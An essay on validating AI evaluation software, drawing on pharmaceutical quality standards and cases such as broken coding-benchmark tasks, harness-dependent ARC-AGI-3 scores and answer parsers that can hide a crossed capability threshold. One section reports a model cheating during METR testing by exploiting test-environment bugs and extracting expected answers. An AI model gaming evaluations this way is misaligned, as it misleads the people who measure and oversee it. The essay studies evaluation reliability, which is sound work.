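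Drug laboratories have separate procedures for checking the instrument and for checking the method. Chapter 1058 of the US Pharmacopeia (USP), a book of quality standards for medicines, covers the instrument. *Harmonizing USP &lt;1058&gt; and GAMP for Analytical Instrument Qualification* (Vuolo-Schuessler, Newton and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that took effect in 2008. That version puts instrument qualification at the base, with method validation, system suitability tests and quality control checks in layers above it. According to the paper, effort in the other layers is wasted if the instrument is unfit. The chapter is guidance, and its coverage of software was thin at the time. A 2025 draft adds the word "system" to the chapter's title, according to *An Enhanced Approach to Analytical Instrument and System Qualification* (McDowall, 2025).

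| Laboratory task | What it establishes | Counterpart in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument qualification | The instrument works across its operating range | Install a fixed version of the harness and test its loader, parser and error handling |
| Method validation | The procedure suits its purpose | Have experts check the tasks, answers and scoring rule, then vary the settings |
| System suitability test | The whole arrangement is performing properly | Run stored replies and a familiar model through the harness before the evaluation |

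The rules for validating a method come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which medicines regulators agree on common guidelines. Before a validation study, a laboratory following EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) writes a protocol that states the procedure's purpose, the characteristics to be tested and the criteria for passing. Most of these characteristics also apply to AI evaluation, some better than others.

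*Accuracy* is closeness to an accepted true value. A laboratory can check it by measuring a material of known content, or by adding a known amount of the drug to the other ingredients and comparing the result with that amount. The guideline suggests, for example, three measurements at each of three concentrations. A known-answer test checks a scorer's accuracy in the same way. The accuracy of the whole evaluation is harder to check because no reference model has an agreed amount of programming ability.

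*Precision* is the scatter between repeated measurements. The guideline distinguishes three kinds of repeat: those under the same conditions, those on different days or with different analysts or equipment, and those between laboratories. An evaluation team could rerun a benchmark unchanged, rerun it with another operator and machine, and then have another organization run it.

*Specificity* means that the result responds only to the substance of interest. Chemists can add impurities and show that the measured potency stays the same. Evaluators could format the same correct answer in several ways and check that the mark stays the same. GSM8K's strict filter would fail this test as a measure of arithmetic, because a dollar sign changed the mark. Laboratories also test *robustness* by deliberately varying the procedure's settings.

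*Range* is the interval of results within which the procedure is accurate and precise enough. It matters at both ends. A test of a dangerous capability resembles what chemists call a limit test, which checks that an impurity stays below a permitted level. For limit tests the guideline normally expects evidence of specificity and a *detection limit*, the smallest amount that the procedure can detect. One accepted estimate is

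$$DL=\frac{3.3\,\sigma}{S},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the response, for example on blank samples, and $S$ is how much the response rises for each added unit of the substance.

Suppose a dangerous-knowledge test has 200 questions with four options each. A model that guesses every answer will average 25%, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is $0.25+0.75k$, so $S$ is 0.75 and the detection limit is $3.3\times0.031/0.75$, or about 0.13. A model could therefore know roughly an eighth of the answers and still be hard to tell from one that knows none. With 1,000 questions, the limit falls to about 0.06. This is only an illustration, because real models also have partial knowledge. Still, a developer who cites a near-chance score as reassurance should be able to give such a figure.

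EMA describes the *system suitability test* as an integral part of the procedure and a regular check of its performance. The operator of a harness could start each evaluation by running some stored replies, including a few that the parser should reject, and a small open model with a known score. If the small model's score drops sharply, as Llama-2-7B's did on TriviaQA under a different inference program, the operator would investigate before testing anything new.

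The laboratory only has to show that a batch of medicine contains what it should, while clinical trials show whether the medicine works. AI developers, by contrast, often use one benchmark both to measure a model's performance and to establish what that performance means outside the test.

### Broken tests in two coding benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original benchmark had too many faulty tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. This was a serious attempt to validate the method, but the review still missed many faults.

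In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one specific solution, as in the pylint example. In another 18.8%, they checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one problem from the mathematics library SymPy cover three issues, only one of which is in the description.

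The 59.4% is a share of the 138 hard problems audited, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit did not cover the other 362. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, close to where progress had stalled. The flaws would have mattered much less when models were scoring 30%, because most models would have failed those problems anyway. Like a laboratory method that is valid only within a certain range, a benchmark can be fit for comparing weak models but not strong ones.

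OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then retracted the recommendation later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 tasks broken (27.4%). In a separate human review, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

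The best pass rate on those tasks had reached 80.3%. By OpenAI's counts, only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, so even if the top model passed all of those, it must also have passed broken tasks that make up 8% to 14% of the benchmark. A model might pass a broken task because the tests accept an incomplete fix, or because it guesses a requirement that the prompt left out. It might also find the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

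OpenAI conducted both audits on benchmarks where it competes, and it has an obvious reason to look for tests that fail its models unfairly. The first audit started from problems that a model kept failing, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept bad work. The second did find some. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. Verifying the harness would have caught almost none of the faults the audits found, because the software ran the tests it had and reported their results.

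### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Experts could look at a task in the coding benchmarks and agree that it was broken. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, is harder to judge. A model's score depends on how efficiently it completes the games compared with people.

OpenAI investigated after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to lost memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one, called *compaction*, that summarizes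 a long conversation instead of cutting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The foundation that runs the benchmark then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These best scores came at different levels of reasoning effort. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, so the choice of harness determines whether reasoning effort appears to matter enormously or hardly at all.

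ARC Prize considers both results legitimate because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both, clearly labeled.

Labels help only if people report them with the scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which had also appeared in TNW's own launch coverage. Both figures were accurate, but they came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

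### From a score to a claim about ability

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is named after, such as reasoning or programming skill. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agreed that the model "clears this bar" but declined to call it artificial general intelligence. The benchmark's games have a narrow scope, fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had said from the start that a top score would not prove general intelligence.

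ARC Prize also designed its measurements around a particular idea of intelligence, which is how quickly someone learns something new. It therefore counts actions as well as completed games, and it tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In a separate setup, the model could write and run code. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

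Laboratories sometimes check a procedure against a second one that works on a different principle. In AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent is a different set of tests. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as the model it replaced. The company revised the index the next day, so the exact number is not very reliable. But a jump on one benchmark without a jump on a broad mixture of others is a reason to keep claims about the model's improvement narrow.

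The most direct checks of construct validity have been for contamination, meaning that a model has seen test material during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5 could vary its approach over 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much task-specific detail the three models produced. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting them.

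Scores can misrepresent ability for reasons other than contamination. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which annotation errors distorted model rankings and others in which benchmark scores often failed to predict practical usefulness. They add that good software can help expose such problems, for instance by running contamination checks. So the three questions are separate, but work on one can produce evidence about another.

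### How to count cheating

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual agent scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

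| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest figure is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

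Each rule rests on an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't do the task properly, which may be too harsh, since a model that finds a shortcut never shows whether it could have done the work. Counting it as success may credit the model with skills it lacks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The estimates also depend on how much cheating METR detects and, METR believes, on the wording of prompts and instructions, which can affect how often a model cheats.

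METR's standard rule is sensible for claims about legitimate software work. For a claim about whether a model can get around restrictions, the successful exploits are the relevant evidence, though a time horizon would be an odd way to report them. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it said that 270 hours was far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. A laboratory whose result fell outside its validated range would also have to rely on other evidence.

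### The argument that no harness is neutral

These cases suggest an objection to the whole idea of validating evaluation software. It goes like this:

1. A benchmark's tasks and reference answers do not determine a score. Somebody also has to choose the prompt, the scoring rule, the model's memory and the treatment of cheating.
2. For many of these choices, more than one setting is defensible.
3. Defensible settings can give very different scores, and sometimes different winners.
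4. Validation can reject a setting that malfunctions or does not suit its purpose, but it cannot rank the settings that remain.
5. Validation therefore cannot pick the right score.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) gives the most systematic evidence for the second and third premises. Parupudi ran 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations, varying the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. Depending on the configuration, gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration. Two of those wins were by only one and three items, so they mean little, but gemma4-31b won 16 configurations and qwen3-14b won eight, usually by wide margins. Changing the option labels from letters to digits in otherwise matched prompts switched the winner from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b, whatever the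 order of the options.

The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that all 26 configurations are *equally* defensible. The choice between reading a written answer and comparing probabilities had the largest effect, and it produced the lowest score of any model, 28%, on questions where guessing gets 25%. A rule that makes a capable model score near chance might well fail method validation. Parupudi also did not separate wrong answers from answers the parser could not read, so a better parser could shrink some of the differences. He tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and does not claim that the effects would be the same size in leading commercial models.

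For agents, the scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a vendor's leaderboard on which six leading models differed by 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro when they shared a scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it switched from that scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%.

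Requiring everyone to use one scaffold gives a clean ranking, but only for that scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* expresses the difficulty by splitting the variance of a score $B(M,H)$, for model $M$ and scaffold $H$, into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B)=\mathrm{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H[B]\big]+\mathrm{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big]+\text{interaction}.$$

The first part is the difference between models after averaging over scaffolds, the second is the difference between scaffolds after averaging over models, and the interaction is the remaining variation, which arises because some scaffolds suit some models better. Suppose model X scores 60 with scaffold A and 72 with B, while model Y scores 66 and 64. The total variance is 18.75, of which the models account for 0.25, the scaffolds for 6.25 and the interaction for 12.25. X and Y are nearly equal on average,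 but Y scores higher with A and X scores higher with B. The paper's alternative to a fixed scaffold is to test every model with several scaffolds and report all the parts.

The best reply to the objection comes from the idea of intended use. A laboratory doesn't ask whether a tablet's potency result or its impurity result is the right one, because the two come from procedures with different purposes. Similarly, in ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness is right for comparing models through a common interface, and the Provider Adapter is right for estimating what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's memory features. The fourth premise is true only when nobody has said what the score is for. Once somebody has stated the purpose, many settings that looked equally defensible no longer are.

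This reply works well for the large differences in memory and scaffolding, but less well for small choices. Almost no purpose requires option labels to be letters rather than digits, yet that choice decided the winner in Parupudi's comparison. When several configurations suit the stated use equally well, the developer has no single right score to report. Parupudi recommends reporting the range, as a laboratory would for variation it cannot remove.

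A developer can also choose the intended use after seeing the results. The ICH guideline addresses this by requiring the protocol before the study, but AI developers have no such rule. *Fortune* found, according to TNW, that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. Some changes favored competitors, and one industry researcher said that scores routinely shift in the final hours before a launch. But readers can't tell a correction from a choice that favors the developer unless the developer committed to a configuration beforehand.

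The reply is weakest for claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. The intended use of such an evaluation is to estimate what a determined person could achieve with the model, so the relevant scaffold is the best one anybody will build, which may not exist yet. A tablet's potency, by contrast, does not depend on tools that people build later. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Anyone who had used the 30.2% to argue that the model could not learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong, even if the harness that produced that score had worked perfectly.

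## Sorting the parts of an evaluation pipeline by GAMP 5 software category

Once a developer has decided what a score is for, it has to decide which of the software behind the score to examine most closely. Some of it, such as Linux, runs on millions of machines, while a team member may have written the scorer last week and shown it to nobody. GAMP 5 sorts software into numbered categories, mainly by how much work went into building or adapting it for the job. Software with more new work in it probably has more undiscovered mistakes.

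### The categories and the usual evidence for each

*Understanding and Interpreting the New GAMP 5 Software Categories* (McDowall, 2009) explained the scheme to laboratory scientists the year after the first edition of GAMP 5 came out. The second edition renamed the categories but kept their numbers.

*Category 1* is infrastructure, such as operating systems, databases, programming languages and office software. Established open-source programs also belong here. The firm records each program's name, version, location and settings, confirms that the installation worked, and runs a simple check. McDowall calls this qualifying the software rather than validating it.

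*Category 3* covers standard products that a firm uses as installed. Users may choose a printer or a storage folder, but they don't change how the product collects or analyzes data. A configurable product can also belong here if the firm keeps the supplier's defaults. The firm writes down its requirements and tests the product against them in a single phase, but it doesn't have to write design documents.

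*Category 4* covers configured products, whose behavior the user changes with the supplier's tools. These changes can alter the results, so the firm assesses the risks of its own configuration and tests it. The category depends on the use as well as the product. For example, McDowall helped validate one program as category 3 on one mass spectrometer, where the laboratory used it as installed, and as category 4 on another, where the laboratory had configured electronic signatures.

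*Category 5* is custom software, including small scripts and macros. The firm has to specify it, control its versions, and test it both alone and with any product it attaches to. Vuolo-Schuessler and colleagues point out that it has no earlier users whose experience could give the firm some confidence.

Category 2 used to be firmware, the software on a chip inside an instrument. GAMP 5 dropped the category in 2008 because firmware had become so varied that it could fit any of the others. It ranges from code that never changes to code that lets users write and store their own routines. McDowall objected that a simple laboratory balance now seemed to need validation, although the US Pharmacopeia called only for qualification. He advised laboratories to keep category 2 for simple instruments and to treat any routine a user writes on one as category 5. An evaluation team could likewise check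 a harness first and then each addition to it.

### A pipeline sorted part by part

The table sorts the parts of a hypothetical developer's evaluation pipeline. The developer runs a model on its own machines, uses LM Eval for some public benchmarks and has written one benchmark itself.

| Part | Category | Main reason | Doubt about the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system and container runtime | 1 | General-purpose software | Slight, if resource limits count as task settings |
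| Inference server | 4 | The operator's settings can change the model's replies | Considerable: it looks like category 1 |
| Open-source harness used as shipped | 3 | The team keeps the defaults | Moderate: some shipped tasks have few users |
| Task configuration file | 4 | The team fills in fields that the harness provides | Considerable: the fields can hold code |
| Custom scorer | 5 | The team wrote it | None |
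| Aggregation notebook | 5 | The team wrote the calculation | Slight |
| Model-graded scorer | 5 for its prompt and parser | The team wrote both | Severe: the model inside fits no category well |

A *container runtime* starts programs in isolated environments. It belongs in category 1, but the limits a team sets on each container's memory and processing power can affect the score, so they are better listed in category 4 with the task's other settings. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration alone changed scores on coding benchmarks by several percentage points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, later recalibrated the time, memory and processing power for its tasks and got fewer timeouts and errors.

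The *inference server* loads the model and generates its replies. It resembles category 1 because it is general-purpose software that many organizations share. McDowall justifies treating category 1 lightly on the grounds that its bugs have little or no effect on the data, which isn't true of an inference server. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes a survey by Pape and colleagues that varied the inference software while keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same. One model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five programs. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points. Some of the differences came from default settings that a user could correct. An operator who left all the defaults alone could claim category 3, but this would be a poor reason to test less.

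A harness used as shipped is the part closest to a standard product, but two shipped tasks can depend on quite different code. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), LM Eval's default MMLU task does not use generated text, so it has no parser to test, while its default MMLU-Pro task extracts answers from generated text. GAMP 5 also originally treated standard products as commercial products whose suppliers could provide evidence, and an open-source project may have little to provide.

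The *task configuration file* tells the harness how to run a benchmark. In LM Eval (lm-evaluation-harness), it is a plain text file of named fields. According to the *Task Configuration Reference*, one field holds the number of solved examples, which is an ordinary setting. Another can hold a template that builds the prompt. A field whose value starts with `!function` calls the user's own Python code, which is category 5. GMP Publishing advises firms to categorize a system's modules and functions, and the same approach works within a file. The file can stay in category 4 if the inventory lists each embedded function separately.

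A custom scorer is the easiest part to categorize, but even a short one can go wrong. An example in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation converts the model's answer and the reference to numbers and checks whether they are close enough. If either conversion fails, the function returns zero. Python can't convert "12,000" because of the comma, so a correct answer in that form would get no credit and appear in the results as an ordinary wrong answer, unless an earlier step had removed the comma.

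An *aggregation notebook* is a document in which an analyst writes and runs code in small blocks to turn marks into a score. The notebook program and the Python language are category 1. The analyst's calculation is custom code, even if it is only three lines long.

With a model-graded scorer, the team can specify and test the instructions and the code that reads the judge model's reply, but nobody wrote the model's behavior as rules that a reviewer could read. The table of contents for the second edition of ISPE's *GAMP® 5 Guide* lists separate appendices for machine learning and software categories.

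### A regular expression in a configuration file

The hardest part to place is often a single line. A *regular expression* is a compact pattern for finding text. lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* gives this one as an example of how a task file can extract an answer:

`The answer is (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

The pattern looks for the words "The answer is" and a space, then captures an optional minus sign and an unbroken run of digits, full stops and commas. From the reply "The answer is 18 apples" it captures 18. It finds nothing in "The answer is $18" because it doesn't allow for a dollar sign. From "The answer is 18." it captures the full stop too, so an exact comparison with 18 fails unless another setting removes the full stop. Another pattern further down the same page avoids this problem by requiring the captured text to end in a digit. The two patterns differ by a few characters, and a reviewer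 could easily miss the difference.

The argument for category 4 is that the harness supplies the filter and the user only fills in a field. McDowall defines configuration as changing a product's function with the supplier's own tools, and his examples include entering text. But he also quotes Appendix M4 of GAMP 5, which puts custom components written in a product's internal scripting language in category 5. He adds that vendors like to call such work "configuration" because custom code has a bad reputation.

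The argument for category 5 is stronger. A regular expression has its own grammar, and whoever writes one adds a rule that wasn't in the product. That rule also determines the score. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved replies from Qwen3-8B to 1,319 GSM8K problems. Accuracy was 54.59% with a rule that looked for certain phrases or an equals sign, 87.87% with one that required four hash signs before the number, and 90.37% with one that took the last number in the reply.

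Choosing between patterns that come with the harness is closer to true configuration, but it also needs testing. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on speeding up models by skipping some of their layers, compared a modified model with its original using LM Eval's two GSM8K filters. The modified model seemed 5.53 points worse with the flexible filter and 5.31 points better with the strict one. It tended to end its replies with a line such as "Confidence: 95%", and the flexible filter took 95 as the answer. The strict filter rejected about a fifth of the original model's replies, some because of a dollar sign, as in Singh's test. The researchers then used the strict filter wherever it found an answer and the flexible one elsewhere. This is sensible, but the combination is new logic, so it belongs in category 5 even though both filters came with the harness.

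Testing such a rule takes little work if the team has saved the replies. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that LM Eval's filter code agreed with all 13,428 saved extractions. The paper notes that this check validated only the extraction step, not the whole harness. The check also didn't establish which rule to use. The strict rule found no answer in more than 200 test replies under each of the three settings, while the flexible rule failed at most once.

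### How the industry treats spreadsheets

Drug makers have dealt with a similar problem for decades with spreadsheets, which can be anything from a list to a program. Under GAMP 5, the spreadsheet package is category 1, but what a user builds with it may be category 3, 4 or 5. Trantow (2021), in *Process Models for the Validation of Excel Applications*, puts a table of text without formulas in category 1. A macro is custom code, which is category 5.

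EMA's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* requires validation at least for spreadsheets with custom code. For other spreadsheets, it says that formulas and other algorithms "should be verified for correctness". Either rule would cover a regular expression, so under this approach a firm would have to test it even if its category remained in dispute.

EMA's other recommendations also suit evaluation software. It favors templates because data from an earlier calculation can remain in a spreadsheet and corrupt the next calculation. Similarly, a variable from an earlier run can stay in a notebook's memory. An analyst can avoid this by restarting the notebook and running every block in order. EMA also encourages checks that reject impossible values. An aggregation notebook could withhold the score if the number of marks differs from the number of questions.

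The number of people who use a file also matters. In a text for its field laboratories, FDA (2018) says that a spreadsheet with several users always needs stringent, documented validation, and that its instructions should assume only the minimum knowledge expected of those users. Someone who makes a spreadsheet for private use may remember that one cell accepts only whole numbers, but other users won't know this. A task file in a public harness has the same problem on a larger scale, because most people who run it have never opened it.

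### What the second edition corrected

Firms came to rely too heavily on the category. McDowall (2010), in *Understanding and Interpreting the GAMP 5 Life Cycle Models for Software*, called each category's life cycle the main way to decide how much validation work to do. Ashworth (2026), in *When Is a Category Not a Category?*, writes that many organizations misused the scheme by assigning one category to a whole system and working through the matching checklist.

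The second edition of GAMP 5 states that systems generally mix components from different categories, that categories 3 to 5 form a continuum, and that the category is only one factor alongside the system's impact, complexity and novelty. It recommends a single label for a whole system only when a firm is deciding how closely to assess the supplier. McDowall had already described the three categories as a continuum in 2009, so the second edition mostly re-emphasized an idea that firms had neglected.

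Ashworth explains that a category can still help estimate the chance that a component contains *residual defects*, meaning mistakes that remain after it goes into use. This chance rises with complexity and novelty. A very complex configuration may therefore be riskier than very simple custom code. A newly released product may need more testing than its category suggests, and an exact copy of a configuration that has already worked may need less.

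To assess risk, a firm has to consider how likely a defect is, how serious its consequences would be, and whether anyone would notice it. FDA's guidance approaches the last two by asking what happens if a software function fails. The maximum reply length is a very simple setting, yet Verma found that raising it from 8 to 1,024 tokens lifted Qwen3-8B's GSM8K accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%. Anyone would question a score of 0.08%, but the score of 51.55% at a 256-token limit could pass for a mediocre model's result, even though the harness had cut off 59.2% of the replies.

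Ashworth's advice about copies should be applied carefully in AI evaluation, because a copied parser may be used on a new model that writes differently, while a copied laboratory configuration usually handles the same kind of data as before. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, pattern matching failed on 97.6% of the replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. The parser was equally old in both cases, so a team should count a new model as a source of novelty even if the harness has not changed.

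### Using the categories to make an inventory

For an evaluation team, the most useful result of this exercise is probably the list of parts, because putting every part in a category requires the team to identify parts it might otherwise overlook. Many teams could immediately name their harness and its version but would have to search for the inference server's settings or the pattern that extracts the answers. Verma reports that among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the inference software.

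The categories also give a first estimate of which code is unexamined, pointing to the custom scorer, the notebook and the code inside task files, which often have one author and no other reader. The estimate is less reliable for code that ships with a harness. LM Eval's fixed answer positions for BBQ, its faulty call to Math-Verify and its DROP scorer were all part of the harness, so a team that used them unchanged would have put them in category 3 and tested them lightly. GAMP 5 treats wide use as evidence that a component works, but a harness can have thousands of users while one of its tasks has very few, and those few may not notice a wrong score.

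A team can correct for this by recording, next to each part's category, who last tested the part against known answers and which models' replies they used. If the entry for a shipped parser is blank, the team should treat the parser as new code.

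## Deciding how much to test under FDA's risk-based guidance

Once a team has an inventory of its pipeline, it must decide how thoroughly to test each part. FDA's February 2026 guidance on Computer Software Assurance gives device makers a procedure for the same decision. The manufacturer states the intended use of each software function, works out whether a failure could compromise safety, chooses tests and other checks that suit the risk, and writes a record.

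FDA calls matching effort to risk a *least-burdensome approach*. In one of its examples, a manufacturer uses a commercial program to analyze company data. For the help menu, the manufacturer only assesses the supplier and installs the program. For functions that connect to the company's databases, it writes a detailed test script, because a failure there could hide a trend in product quality.

### Intended use and high process risk

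FDA recommends assessing risk function by function, because a single program can have several uses with different risks. In one example, a manufacturer buys software to manage products that fail to meet requirements. One function opens a new case. If it fails, the case starts late, but the manufacturer has other procedures for setting the affected products aside. Another function prompts the user to decide whether to correct or remove products that have already left the company. If it fails, unsafe devices could stay in use, so this function gets more rigorous testing.

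A function poses a *high process risk* when its failure "may result in a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety". If an electronic signature function fails, the manufacturer may violate a regulation, but FDA does not consider the function high risk because its failure would not make patients less safe. FDA acknowledges that process risks lie on a spectrum, but uses two classes because it is mainly concerned with the high-risk functions.

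The manufacturer has to consider all *reasonably foreseeable* failures, not only likely ones. FDA's example is a power outage, which may be unlikely on any given day but is foreseeable over the life of a system. An evaluation team therefore doesn't need to estimate the probability of a parser bug, which would be difficult. Dollar signs, line breaks and missing fields have all caused published harnesses to mark answers incorrectly, so a team could hardly call such failures unforeseeable.

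In two of FDA's examples, a human check determines whether a software feature is rated high risk. The feature, part of a manufacturer's planning software, orders materials and delivers them to the production line. In the first example, a qualified person checks the materials before use and should reject a wrong delivery, so FDA rates the process risk as intermediate, which counts as "not high". In the second, the software also does the checking. A wrong material could then end up in a device, so the feature is high risk, even though the ordering code may be identical.

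The same reasoning explains why FDA lists software functions as generally high risk if they measure or inspect a product, or decide whether it is acceptable, "with limited or no additional human awareness or review". A function that only collects data for people to review generally poses a lower risk.

### One harness with two uses

Suppose a developer has a harness with 200 difficult tasks in a dangerous field. The model ends each task with a free-text answer, which a parser extracts and compares with an answer key. Researchers run the harness on each new version of a model during training and plot the scores on an internal dashboard. The safety team uses the same harness before release, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model solves at least 25% of the tasks.

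| | Training dashboard | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Show researchers how the model is changing | Decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards |
| Result of a wrong score | Researchers misread a trend or waste a training run | The developer may release the model without the safeguards |
| Other checks | Researchers compare the score with other benchmarks | None, if the decision depends on the percentage alone |
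| Process risk | Not high | High |
| Testing | A short exploratory session and an automated set of known answers | Scripted tests, planted defects, baselines and transcript reading |

A harness tests the model, which is an AI developer's product, and software that automates product testing is part of production. The threshold test is therefore closer to a final inspection. FDA says that tools for testing other software often carry lower risk, but it is referring to tools that test a manufacturer's production software.

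The dashboard's classification depends on researchers using it only as a dashboard. In the data-analysis example, FDA rates the reporting functions as not high risk partly because the manufacturer doesn't use the reports to make quality decisions. If the AI developer starts running the threshold test only when the dashboard shows a score above 15%, a falsely low score could prevent that safety test from running. The dashboard would then need the same scrutiny as the threshold test.

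A human check can lower the risk of the threshold test, but only if the person would notice the error. In the restocking example, the qualified person examines the materials, but a release committee that sees only "24%" has examined nothing comparable. Someone who rereads only the accepted answers will also miss the problem if the parser has been rejecting correct ones. For the check to work, a competent person has to read rejected answers before the developer decides.

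### How a parser can hide a crossed threshold

Suppose the model solves 56 of the 200 tasks, or 28%, but the parser wrongly rejects eight of the 56 correct answers. The harness then reports 48 solved tasks, or 24%, so the model appears to be below the threshold.

A scorer could realistically reject one in seven correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based scorers on answers to mathematics problems and found that they accepted only 86% of the correct ones on average. The rate of wrong rejections was higher for answers from stronger models. When these scorers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a similar imbalance, with a rule-based scorer that wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers and wrongly accepted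 none. One of the rejected answers was 0.028672, which the answer key gave as the equivalent fraction 448/15625.

These errors don't cancel out. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of scorer errors, give a formula that converts to the expected score:

$$q=\rho^{+}+(1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,s,$$

where $s$ is the true share of correct answers, $q$ is the share that the scorer accepts on average, $\rho^{+}$ is the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, and $\rho^{-}$ is the rate at which it rejects correct ones. With $\rho^{+}=0$ and $\rho^{-}=1/7$, a true score of 28% becomes 24%. The direction can differ with other scorers. Gupta and Joshi found that unit tests for code more often accept wrong programs, which would make a model look more capable than it is.

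Chance also affects the result, because 200 tasks are a small sample. If the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind is 28%, it will solve fewer than 50 of the 200 about 15% of the time. With the faulty parser, the harness will report fewer than 50 about 60% of the time. The developer can reduce the effect of chance by adding tasks, but that won't fix the parser.

A score of 24% doesn't look wrong. If the same parser lowered a product team's score on a public benchmark by four points, the embarrassed team would probably investigate, but here the safety reviewer finds the low score reassuring. Comparing it with the previous model's score may not help, because the parser would have lowered that score too.

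### Scripted and unscripted tests

In *scripted testing*, testers write the test cases and expected results before they start. For a high-risk function, the plan may also include detailed steps and an independent review. In *unscripted testing*, nobody prescribes the tester's actions in advance. FDA describes several forms, all of which suit a harness.

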